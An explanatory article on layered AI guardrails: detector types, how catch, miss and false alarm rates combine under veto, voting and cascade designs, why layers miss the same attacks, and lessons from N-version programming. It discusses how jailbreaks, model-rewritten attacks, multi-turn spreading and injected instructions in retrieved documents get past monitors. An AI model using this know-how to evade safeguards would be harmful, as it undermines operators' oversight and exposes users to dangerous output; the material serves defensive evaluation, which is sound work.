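# Layered AI guardrails: how catch rates combine and how input mutation lowers them

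## Detectors, layers and catch rates

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in reply to text. Companies that offer one to the public train it to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with a cyberattack, but people keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get the model to answer anyway. Operators therefore place separate detectors around the model. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind built detectors for its Gemini models because current training methods do not make refusals robust enough.

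A *layer* is one detector or safeguard that can block a request or a response, and a *stack* is several layers protecting the same model. Every layer misses some attacks. A stack can help because an attack has to get past all of its layers.

This reasoning comes from safety engineering. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist James Reason (1990) argued that an accident in a well-protected system needs a "trajectory of opportunity" through several defences at once. The picture of Swiss cheese slices whose holes line up came later. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces it to a suggestion that Rob Lee made in the early 1990s and that Reason published in 2000. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that the holes in this picture open and close at random, whereas an attacker searches for them.

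### What each layer reads

The simplest layer is a set of pattern rules, which block any text that matches a list of forbidden words or regular expressions (search patterns for text). Rules take little compute, and anyone can see why one fired. But they catch only the wording their writer foresaw, which *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and test of guardrails, identifies as their main weakness.

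A likelihood filter measures how unusual a prompt's text is, regardless of its meaning. It usually does this by calculating perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and high for a string of random characters. Wang and colleagues set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plainly worded harmful prompt in a standard test set, then tested the filter against nine kinds of attack. It stopped 38% of the attacks that contain an unreadable string of characters and none of the attacks of the other eight kinds.

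Trained guard models classify text by its meaning. Developers train them on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, and they are less reliable on text unlike those examples. They range from small classifiers such as Meta's Prompt Guard, with 86 million parameters, to Llama Guard, a 7-billion-parameter language model retrained for this one task. An LLM judge is a general-purpose model that receives the text with written instructions and returns a verdict. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) compares four designs for a guard in front of an AI agent. It reports that a fine-tuned classifier did well on agents represented in its training data, but settles on an LLM classifier. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a judge about as capable as the model it protects can double the computing cost of serving a request.

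A probe is a small classifier trained on the protected model's activations, the long lists of numbers an LLM computes as it processes text. The simplest probe is a weighted sum of those numbers. Since the model computes its activations anyway, a probe adds very little computation. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion. A probe does require access to the model's internals, and *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) adds the more basic limit that a probe can find evidence only of behaviours the model represents in its activations.

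An output filter can apply any of these techniques to the response. *Language Model Security Modules* says that such a filter has the drawback of judging a response only after the model has written it. This is now less of a drawback, because Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers check the response in batches of tokens as the model generates it and can stop it partway. It also matters whether the filter can read the prompt. The Anthropic team replaced a pair of classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the response alone, with a single classifier that reads both together. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against the single classifier, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older pair. That is less than half as many per attempt, though the ratio is uncertain because it rests on a count of only two.

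These differences in input are the practical reason to mix detector types. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends using activation monitors together with independent input and output filters. It also advises giving the filters the conversation history, because harmful intent can be spread over several turns.

### From a score to a block

Most layers produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold. *SelfGrader* (2026) describes an input guard that computes a score *s* for each query and compares it with a threshold τ. If *s* is above τ, the user gets a fixed safe reply and the model never runs; otherwise the query goes through. The exceptions are pattern rules, which either match or don't, and LLM judges that return only a verdict.

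Three rates describe how such a rule performs:

- catch rate: *d* = P(*s* > τ, given that the input is an attack)
- miss rate: *m* = 1 − *d*
- false alarm rate: *f* = P(*s* > τ, given that the input is harmless)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a guard model scores 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless requests. With the threshold at 0.8, it blocks 70 of the attacks and 5 of the harmless requests, so *d* is 70%, *m* is 30% and *f* is 0.5%. With the threshold at 0.5, it blocks 85 attacks and 30 harmless requests, so *d* rises to 85% and *f* rises to 3%. Moving the threshold can improve *d* or *f*, but not both. A catch rate therefore means little without its false alarm rate, since a layer that blocks every request catches 100% of attacks.

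Operators balance false alarms against missed attacks in different ways. For most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measure how many attacks it catches. Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of error rates. They give a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary harmless traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. These weights reflect a judgement about what users will tolerate, and another operator could reasonably choose different ones.

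Both rates also depend on the inputs. Kramár and colleagues tested the probe that they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge, on several sets of prompts about cyberattacks:

| Test set | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| *Miss rate* | | |
| Short attack prompts | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks placed in very long inputs | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 26.25% | 13.51% |
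| Attacks in already published disguises | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten by another model | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| *False alarm rate* | | |
| Short ordinary requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short harmless security questions | 6.71% | 14.09% |

On short attack prompts the two layers look identical. The probe misses twice as many rewritten attacks as the judge, but only about a quarter as many attacks in published disguises. Kramár and colleagues suspect that mislabelled prompts account for some of the errors, so small gaps deserve little weight. A layer's catch rate is therefore meaningful only for a specified set of attacks, and the row of rewritten attacks is an early sign of how mutation, the automatic alteration of attacks, can affect it.

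False alarm rates vary just as much. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in one general exam benchmark and 26.05% of those in a harder, graduate-level one. The denominator also matters. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a month-long trial, but that traffic includes real attacks, so the actual false alarm rate should be slightly lower.

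### Attempts, requests and attackers

A catch rate is the share of attempts that a layer blocks, where an attempt is one prompt sent once. Few attackers stop after one attempt. An attacker can send a hundred versions of the same harmful question and needs only one to work. A layer that blocks 99 of them has a per-attempt catch rate of 99%, but the attacker still gets the answer.

Counting by attacker changes the result again. An attacker may have many questions and plenty of time, and will remember what worked, so a method that gets answers to most questions is worth far more to them than one lucky answer. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their final system, testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, all aimed at eight target questions connected with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one serious vulnerability, meaning a method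 that answers more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. That is a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts, but it also means that one person had a working method after 30 hours.

The 0.005 per thousand counts working methods, so it can't be converted into a miss rate of 0.0005%. It leaves out every prompt that got past the classifiers but unlocked answers to five questions or fewer. Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts and hours per vulnerability can also rank systems differently. Anthropic's single classifier and its later cascade (in which a classifier that uses more compute examines only what a lighter one has flagged) had almost the same rate of serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, 0.00885 and 0.00878. But testers needed less time to find one in the cascade, 33 hours on average. The hours would matter more to an operator worried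 about a determined individual.

Benchmarks sometimes average together results measured in different units. Of the nine kinds of attack in Wang and colleagues' tests, some are fixed lists of prompts, while others are programs that keep revising a prompt in response to the target.

### Passing a layer and succeeding

A prompt that gets past a layer can still fail, because the model may refuse it, misunderstand it or give a useless answer. Wang and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the guardrail allows the exchange and their judge, GPT-4o, rates the response 5 for harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5. They report the share of attacks that pass the guardrail separately from the attack success rate. The figures below are averages over their nine kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024.

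| Layer on the input | Attacks that pass the layer | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | all | 23.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 95.8% | 23.9% |
| Llama Guard | 70.4% | 22.7% |
| Prompt Guard | 59.7% | 16.3% |
| SelfDefend (a second LLM as judge) | 42.5% | 16.0% |
| WildGuard | 35.2% | 14.3% |

Llama Guard blocked almost 30% of the attacks, but the attack success rate fell by only one percentage point, probably because the model would have refused most of the blocked attacks anyway. Attack success rates are nearly equal with Prompt Guard and SelfDefend, although their pass rates differ by 17 points. The success rate appears slightly higher with the perplexity filter, but this is probably noise, since some of the attacks generate new prompts on each run.

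In Wang and colleagues' results, subtracting an output guard's pass rate from 100% does not give its catch rate. They count an output guard as failing only when it misses harmful content, and a refusal contains none, so each output guard's pass rate equals the attack success rate. For Llama Guard applied to responses, both are 22.5%. Subtraction would suggest a catch rate of 77.5%, but 76.3% of the attacks failed with no guard at all.

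An answer that gets past the guardrails may still be poor, because disguising a request tends to make the model worse at the task. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two jailbreak methods on a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked plainly, and 49% and 32.3% under the two methods. The gap between the two methods is worrying because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

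A filter that checks a response during generation may block it only after the user has received part of it, so harmful content can still get out. In their tests on stored jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as stopped if the classifier flags it at any point, and they acknowledge that this may understate the attack success rate.

### A running example

The stack below is a made-up example with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. Layer A is a set of pattern rules, layer B is a trained guard model, and layer C is an LLM judge. All three layers receive the same 1,000 attacks and 10,000 harmless requests, each sent once, and their thresholds stay fixed.

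| Layer | Catch rate *d* | Miss rate *m* | False alarm rate *f* | Attacks missed of 1,000 | Harmless requests blocked of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (rules) | 60% | 40% | 0.5% | 400 | 50 |
| B (guard model) | 80% | 20% | 1% | 200 | 100 |
| C (LLM judge) | 90% | 10% | 2% | 100 | 200 |

The stack follows a veto rule, meaning it blocks an attack whenever any layer does. An attack therefore gets through only if A, B and C all miss it, and the share of attacks that all three miss is the joint miss rate, *M*. *M* cannot be calculated from the table alone, because the table does not show how much the layers' misses overlap. The 100 attacks that C misses might all be among the 400 that A misses, or none of them might be. Multiplying the three miss rates gives *M* only if the layers miss independently.

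## How catch rates combine when layers err independently

We can find the joint miss rate under a veto rule by following the attacks from layer to layer. Of the 1,000 attacks in the running example, layer A (the pattern rules) misses 400. If layer B (the guard model) misses 20% of those 400, 80 are left. If layer C (the LLM judge) misses 10% of those 80, 8 get through. The joint miss rate *M* is then 0.8%, and the stack catches 99.2%.

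Written out in full, the calculation is:

*M* = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed)

This equation is always true. The difficulty is that the table in the running example gives B's miss rate on all 1,000 attacks, and the equation needs B's miss rate on the 400 that A missed. Independence means that these two rates are the same, because knowing that A missed an attack tells you nothing about whether B will miss it too. Each conditional probability then becomes an ordinary miss rate, and for *n* layers:

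*M* = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ

stack catch rate = 1 − *M*

An operator doesn't need to assume independence when testing a layer only on the attacks that got past all the others. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Dividing 4.4 by 86 gives the classifiers a miss rate of about 5% on attacks that the model would otherwise have answered, which is the right rate to multiply by the model's own miss rate of 86%.

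Each layer's catch rate often comes from a test of that layer alone, and people multiply the layers' miss rates on the assumption that the layers are independent. Yang (2026) tested this assumption in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, using guards for AI agents (systems that let a model take actions such as deleting a database). Of 560 proposed actions that a guard should block, a set of 174 pattern rules missed 13.4% and an LLM judge missed 10.5%. Multiplying these rates predicts that the two together would miss 1.4%, or about 8 actions, and they missed 7. The prediction was close for this pair, although 7 misses is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Predictions were poor for pairs of LLM judges, which tended to miss the same actions.

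### Why each new layer adds less

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−log₁₀ *M* = (−log₁₀ *m*₁) + (−log₁₀ *m*₂) + … + (−log₁₀ *m*ₙ)

In the running example, A contributes 0.40, B contributes 0.70 and C contributes 1.00. The total is 2.10, and 10 to the power −2.10 is 0.008, as before. Each unit on this scale is a tenfold cut in the number of attacks that get through. A layer's contribution doesn't depend on which other layers are present, and C alone contributes nearly as much as A and B together.

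In percentage points, by contrast, a layer's contribution depends heavily on what is already there:

| Order in which the layers join | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 60% | 92% (+32 points) | 99.2% (+7.2 points) |
| C, then B, then A | 90% | 98% (+8 points) | 99.2% (+1.2 points) |

A removes 60% of the attacks that the other layers would let through. Alone, it removes 600 of 1,000 attacks. If B and C are already in place, only 20 attacks are left, and A removes 12 of them. This raises the combined catch rate by only 1.2 percentage points, but it cuts the number of attacks that get through from 20 to 8.

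If *n* independent layers each miss a share *m* of attacks, together they miss *m* to the power *n*. Reaching a target miss rate *M* therefore takes *n* = log *M* / log *m* layers, rounded up. For example, if each layer misses 20% of attacks, an operator needs six layers (5.7 rounded up) to let through at most one attack in 10,000.

Multiplying failure rates can also give implausibly low probabilities of harm. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 with a set of techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If ten of the weaker techniques fail independently, and harm requires all ten to fail at once, the probability of harm is one in ten billion. But if there is a one-in-a-million chance that a single event disables all ten, the true probability is about 10,000 times higher. Testing can't rule out an event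 that rare, so the one-in-ten-billion figure rests mainly on the assumption that the techniques fail independently.

A layer also catches its usual share of attacks only when it can inspect them. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, illustrate this with made-up rates for prompt injection, an attack that slips instructions into text the model reads. When the user types the instructions, the model refuses 60% of the attacks, an input classifier catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%. The share that gets through is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%.

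When the instructions sit in a document that the system retrieves, the input classifier never reads them. The model alone lets 80% of these attacks through. Adding the input classifier lowers this only to 76%, and adding the output filter lowers it to 42%. Having a separate model with no permissions read the document and pass on a summary helps most, lowering the share to about 4%. An operator therefore needs to multiply the layers' miss rates separately for each kind of attack. A simulation by Darapaneni and colleagues came within 1.5 percentage points of the formula, but it treats the layers as independent, so it checks the arithmetic without testing whether they are.

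### Voting

Under two-out-of-three voting, the stack blocks an attack only if at least two of its three layers flag it. There are four ways for this to happen in the running example:

| Layers that flag the attack | Calculation | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 43.2% |
| B and C only | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 28.8% |
| A and C only | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 10.8% |
| A and B only | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 4.8% |
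| **Total blocked** | | **87.6%** |

This is worse than using C alone, which catches 90%. Of the 124 attacks per 1,000 that get through, C flagged 72, but A and B both missed them.

Voting works better when the layers are about equally good. Three layers that each catch 80% of attacks reach 89.6% by a two-out-of-three vote. Even then, the vote beats a single layer only if each layer catches more than half of the attacks. Three layers that each catch 40% reach only 35.2%. A veto always catches at least as many attacks as a vote, because it blocks everything a vote would block. Voting is useful because it reduces false alarms, since one mistaken layer can't block a harmless request on its own.

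### Cascades

Suppose B and C form a cascade. B screens every request and passes only the ones it flags to C, which makes the final decision. B flags 800 of the 1,000 attacks and C flags 90% of those, or 720, so the cascade catches 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of attacks. Under a veto, the same two layers catch 1 − (0.2 × 0.1) = 98%.

C alone catches 90% of attacks. Adding B under a veto raises that by 8 points, because B catches some attacks that C misses. Adding B in the cascade lowers it by 18 points, because any attack that B misses goes through without reaching C. Miss rates multiply under a veto, but catch rates multiply in a cascade of this kind, so the cascade can never catch more than its weakest stage.

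The main reason to build a cascade is cost, since the expensive layer reads only a fraction of the traffic. Lowering the first stage's threshold can also keep the loss in catch rate small. If B flagged 98% of attacks, the cascade would catch 0.98 × 0.9 = 88.2%, close to C's 90%. B would also flag many more harmless requests, but C would clear most of them. Anthropic compares this to escalating a request to a manager, whereas the older system might have refused it.

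Kramár and colleagues use a different design in which the first stage can also block requests. Their probe has two thresholds. It allows a request that scores below the lower one, blocks a request that scores above the upper one, and sends everything in between to an LLM judge. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 50% of attacks score above the upper threshold, 40% fall in between and 10% score below the lower one. If the judge catches 90% of the attacks it receives, the cascade catches 0.5 + (0.4 × 0.9) = 86%.

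In their tests, combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave a lower weighted error than using the Gemini model alone. Sending more requests to the judge lowered the error only up to a point, after which it rose again, probably because the judge's verdict replaces the probe's even when the probe was right. The uncertainty is large, and most of the settings they compared have overlapping error bars.

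Operators can also combine a cascade with a veto. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a safety report on a model that browses the web and uses other software, describes a cascade for biological risks. A fast classifier checks whether the content is about biology, and if it is, a slower reasoning model decides whether it is dangerous. The agent's own refusals are a layer outside the cascade, so an attack has to get past both the agent and the cascade. The joint miss rate is the agent's miss rate multiplied by the cascade's. In the running example, putting A alongside the cascade of B and C gives *M* = 0.4 × (1 − 0.72) = 11.2%, so the stack catches 88.8%.

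### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ shows how a company can use a cascade to cut costs. It started with a single classifier that read the prompt and response together and cost 50% more to run than the older pair of classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of a full-sized one. The smaller classifier checks all traffic and uses about a third as much compute. They set its threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's earlier internal testing. It sends about 10% of traffic to the full-sized classifier, which makes the final decision. If running the full-sized classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier. Much of that saving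 came from the newer full-sized classifier, which used 3 times less compute by itself.

The final version, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, replaces the smaller classifier with a probe. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. That classifier doesn't have the last word. The system calculates a weighted average of the two scores and blocks if the result is high enough:

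final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a final score above 0 (the real threshold isn't public). If the probe scores an exchange 3 and the classifier scores it −2, the final score is 0.75 and the system blocks it, even though the classifier alone would have allowed it. If the probe's score is only 1 and the classifier's is still −2, the final score is −0.35 and the exchange goes through. A strict cascade would release both exchanges, and a veto would block both.

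Unlike a strict cascade, a cascade that averages the two scores can catch attacks that the classifier alone would miss, but it still can't catch an attack that the probe fails to escalate. In a test on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks, an averaging cascade beat the Haiku-based classifier alone while using about a hundredth of the computing power. The two catch rates aren't enough to predict this result, because it depends on how far each score lies from the threshold.

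During the month-long trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what it received. If the probe had blocked everything it escalated, users would have seen about 110 times as many refusals.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Traffic sent to a second stage | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
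| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | none | 0.01871 |
| Single classifier | 150 | none | 0.00885 |
| Two-classifier cascade | 27.8 | about 10% | 0.00878 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | about 5.5% | 0.00505 |

The fall in computation is clear, but the improvement in the last row is not. It is based on a single vulnerability, and fewer than two would be expected at the two-classifier cascade's rate over the same number of attempts. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards and half of the target questions before testing the two cascades, and the systems protected different Claude models. Outside the reward programme, expert testers using automated tools found jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade that worked across the target questions.

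The paper doesn't report what share of attacks each stage catches, so nobody can use it to check the multiplication rule. It does support the narrower conclusion that a lightweight first stage with a low threshold can save most of the compute without an obvious loss of protection.

### The assumptions behind the multiplication

The 99.2% estimate for the running example depends on five assumptions. If one of them fails, the estimate may be too high or too low, depending on how it fails.

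1. **The layers miss independently on the same input.** If attacks that fool one layer tend to fool the others, the true *M* is higher than the product and the stack catches less than 99.2%. If the layers tend to miss different attacks, *M* is lower. For a strict cascade the error runs the other way. B followed by C catches 72% if their misses are independent, but 80% if C misses only attacks that B misses too.

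2. **The miss rates come from the kind of attacks that will arrive.** Harder attacks make the true *M* higher than the estimate, and easier ones make it lower. The errors multiply, so if each of the three miss rates is really twice as high, *M* is 6.4%, or eight times the estimate. Yang found that the pattern rules missed 6.1% of dangerous actions in a set that their developers had used to find and fix gaps. They missed 52.9% in a set about cloud accounts, databases and other systems that the rules weren't written for. It is just as risky to combine rates from different test sets. In OpenAI's cascade, the topic classifier caught 96% of biology content in a sample resembling ordinary traffic, while the reasoning model caught 83.8% of dangerous content in a set chosen to be difficult. Multiplying them gives 80.4%, but that isn't the cascade's catch rate on either set.

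3. **No layer changes what another layer reads.** Suppose an earlier layer shortens a prompt and removes the part that would have alerted C. If C's miss rate rises from 10% to 30% as a result, *M* triples to 2.4%. The error can also go the other way, for example if an earlier layer tidies up garbled text and makes C's job easier. Output filters need particular care because they read what the model writes, so their miss rates should come from responses that the protected model actually gives.

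4. **The attacker makes one attempt.** The 0.8% is the chance that a single attack gets past the stack, so it is too optimistic about an attacker who keeps trying.

5. **Every layer is running and able to block.** If C breaks down and the service carries on without it, *M* rises from 0.8% to 8%. A failure that disables every layer at once is worse. If this happens with probability *q*, the joint miss rate becomes *q* + (1 − *q*) × *M*, so a 1% chance of a shared failure raises it from 0.8% to 1.8%. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, warns that even a small common cause can dominate when the separate failure probabilities are low. A service that refuses all requests during a breakdown avoids this problem, and its true *M* is lower than the estimate.

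A layer can also be running and still not block. One of the judges in Yang's tests answered "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, meaning that a person should look at them. Whether those are catches depends on whether someone reads them in time, and switching between counting them as catches and as misses reversed five of Yang's conclusions. Software faults can have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues found during development and testing that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could act as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were.

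## What changes when layers miss the same attacks

The 99.2% estimate for the running example assumes that the layers miss independently. To see what happens when they don't, take just B (the guard model), which misses 200 of the 1,000 attacks, and C (the LLM judge), which misses 100. If their misses are independent, 20 attacks get past both. Suppose a test finds 68 instead:

| | C catches | C misses | Total |
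|---|---|---|---|
| B catches | 768 | 32 | 800 |
| B misses | 132 | 68 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Each layer's miss rate is the same as before, so testing B and C separately would not show any difference. But the joint miss rate *M* is 6.8% instead of 2%, so the two layers together catch 93.2% of attacks instead of 98%.

The *miss correlation*, φ (phi), measures this overlap. For each layer, write 1 next to every attack it misses and 0 next to every attack it catches. φ is the ordinary correlation between the two columns. It is 0 if the layers miss independently, positive if they tend to miss the same attacks and negative if they tend to miss different ones. For two layers:

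*M* = *m*₁*m*₂ + φ × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The formula follows from the definition of correlation as the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. The covariance of the columns is *M* − *m*₁*m*₂, and a column with a share *m* of 1s has a standard deviation of √(*m*(1 − *m*)). The formula is therefore exact, whatever causes the overlap.

For B and C, the product of the miss rates is 0.02 and the square root is √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.12. With φ = 0.4, *M* is 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.068, as in the table. A φ of 0.4 is realistic for some pairs, since Yang found a median φ of 0.43 between LLM judges when "review" verdicts counted as misses.

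B is useful despite this overlap. C alone lets 100 attacks through, and B stops 32 of them, though it would stop 80 if the misses were independent. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) apply the same formula to guardrails and point out that a second layer helps whenever it blocks anything the first lets through. They also warn that φ must come from tests in which both layers receive the same prompts. If an attacker writes one prompt that beats B and another that beats C, that doesn't show that any single prompt gets past both.

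A small correlation raises *M* by a larger factor when each layer misses fewer attacks. For B and C, a φ of 0.1 raises *M* from 2% to 3.2%. For two layers that each miss 1% of attacks, the same φ raises *M* from 0.01% to 0.109%, so about 11 times as many attacks get past both layers.

### How large the overlap can be

The two layers can't share more misses than the better layer has. C misses 100 attacks, so *M* can't exceed 10%. Putting *M* = 0.1 into the formula gives φ = (0.1 − 0.02) / 0.12 = 0.67, the highest value possible for this pair. In general, if *m*₁ is the smaller miss rate:

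maximum φ = √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₂) / (*m*₂(1 − *m*₁)))

The maximum value of φ is 1 only when the two layers have equal miss rates. For layers that miss 5% and 50% of attacks, it is 0.23, so a correlation that looks weak can mean the second layer adds nothing. Yang therefore also reports φ as a fraction of its maximum.

*M* can't fall below zero either, which limits φ for B and C to −0.17 or higher. Their combined catch rate can therefore be anywhere from 90% to 100%:

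| φ | Joint miss rate *M* | Combined catch rate | Attacks B stops out of the 100 C misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.17 | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| 0 | 2% | 98% | 80 |
| 0.17 | 4% | 96% | 60 |
| 0.4 | 6.8% | 93.2% | 32 |
| 0.67 | 10% | 90% | 0 |

With three layers, the correlations between pairs are not enough to calculate *M*. Suppose every pair among A, B and C has a φ of 0. B and C then share 20 misses. A could miss all 20 of those attacks or none of them without changing the number of misses it shares with B or with C. *M* could therefore be anything from 0 to 2%, while multiplication gives 0.8%. An operator with three or more layers should count the attacks that get past all of them.

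### Hard attacks create correlation by themselves

Layers with nothing in common can still miss the same attacks, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose 80% of attacks are plain and 20% are hard. Two layers each miss 2% of the plain attacks and 50% of the hard ones, and their misses are independent within each group.

Out of 1,000 attacks, each layer misses 16 plain ones and 100 hard ones, or 11.6% in total. The second layer misses half of the 100 hard attacks that got past the first, and 2% of the 16 plain ones. Both layers therefore miss about 50 attacks, which makes the joint miss rate *M* 5.0%. This is nearly four times the 1.3% obtained by multiplying 11.6% by 11.6%, and φ is 0.36.

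The result would be the same even if different companies had built these two layers from different data. Hard attacks make up 20% of all attacks but 86% of those that the first layer misses. The second layer therefore misses 43% of the attacks that reach it, although it would miss only 11.6% of all attacks if it saw every one.

The error grows as the operator adds layers. A third layer with the same miss rates lowers *M* to 2.5%, while multiplication predicts 0.16%. By then, almost all the attacks that still get through are hard ones, so each further layer only halves their number. The operator would need 11 such layers in total to let through no more than one attack in 10,000, but would expect to need 5 if they assumed independence.

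### Why separately written programs fail together

Software engineers faced this problem decades before AI guardrails existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer most of the programs give. Engineers first proposed it in 1978, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), and people are experimenting with it again because LLMs have made code easy to write. At first, engineers hoped that programs written separately would also fail independently.

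Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why they generally would not. They imagine all the programs that teams might write for a task, and let θ(*x*) be the share of those programs that fail on input *x*. Pick two programs at random. On a particular input *x* they fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

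P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over inputs, Var is the variance, and (E[θ])² is the prediction under independence. Unless every input is equally hard, the variance is positive and two programs chosen this way will fail together more often than independence predicts.

For guardrails, θ(*x*) can stand for the share of layers of a given kind that would miss attack *x*. In the example above, θ is 0.02 for 80% of attacks and 0.5 for the rest. Its variance, 0.037, equals the gap between the predicted 1.3% and the true 5.0%.

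A low failure rate is no evidence of independence, because independence depends on how much difficulty varies from input to input. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small made-up example in which 99% of inputs never cause any program to fail. The average program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but they do so 0.37% of the time, or about 110 times as often.

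Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many programs a majority vote needs when programs tend to fail on the same inputs. They had no data on θ, so they assumed a distribution in which the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 and no input makes more than a tenth of programs fail. Under that assumption, getting the system's failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, compared with 5 if the programs failed independently.

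They also found that adding programs can make a majority vote less reliable, because some inputs may defeat most of the programs. Guardrails that vote have the same problem with any group of attacks that each layer misses more than half the time.

The model describes an average over all the pairs that teams might produce. A particular pair could do better or worse, and its two programs might even fail on entirely different inputs. An engineer also can't use the model to predict a new system's reliability, because estimating θ for even one input would require many separately written programs, as Littlewood and colleagues note.

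### How different designs can beat independence

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same pool, so the inputs that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two programs come from different development methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance then becomes a covariance:

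P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance between two designs' misses can be negative. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that attacks come in two equally common types. Design A misses 2% of type 1 and 20% of type 2, while design B misses 20% of type 1 and 2% of type 2. Each misses 11% overall, and within each type their misses are independent.

| Pair of layers | Calculation | Joint miss rate |
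|---|---|---|
| Two of design A | ½ × 0.02² + ½ × 0.2² | 2.0% |
| Prediction under independence | 0.11 × 0.11 | 1.2% |
| One A and one B | ½ × 0.02 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2 × 0.02 | 0.4% |

The mixed pair beats independence because each design is good at the attacks that the other often misses.

It is much less clear that this happens in practice. According to a 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from one experiment on separately written programs and a negative one in data from another, in which researchers had planted the errors. The reviewers considered the second case contrived and saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system.

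Mixing designs can still help when the correlation is positive. On average, a pair with one layer of design A and one of design B has a joint miss rate no higher than the midpoint between the rates for two A's and two B's. For a stack with a veto rule and several equally good designs, Littlewood and Miller's result favors spreading the layers as evenly as possible across the designs. For example, five layers from three designs would split 2, 2 and 1 instead of 3, 1 and 1.

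The condition that the designs are equally good matters. Suppose design B missed 60% of type 1 and 20% of type 2. A and B together would then miss 2.6% of attacks, less than the 4.4% predicted under independence but more than the 2.0% missed by two layers of design A. An operator choosing a second layer has to consider both how many attacks it misses and how much those attacks overlap with the ones the first layer misses.

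### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs from the same specification, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor.

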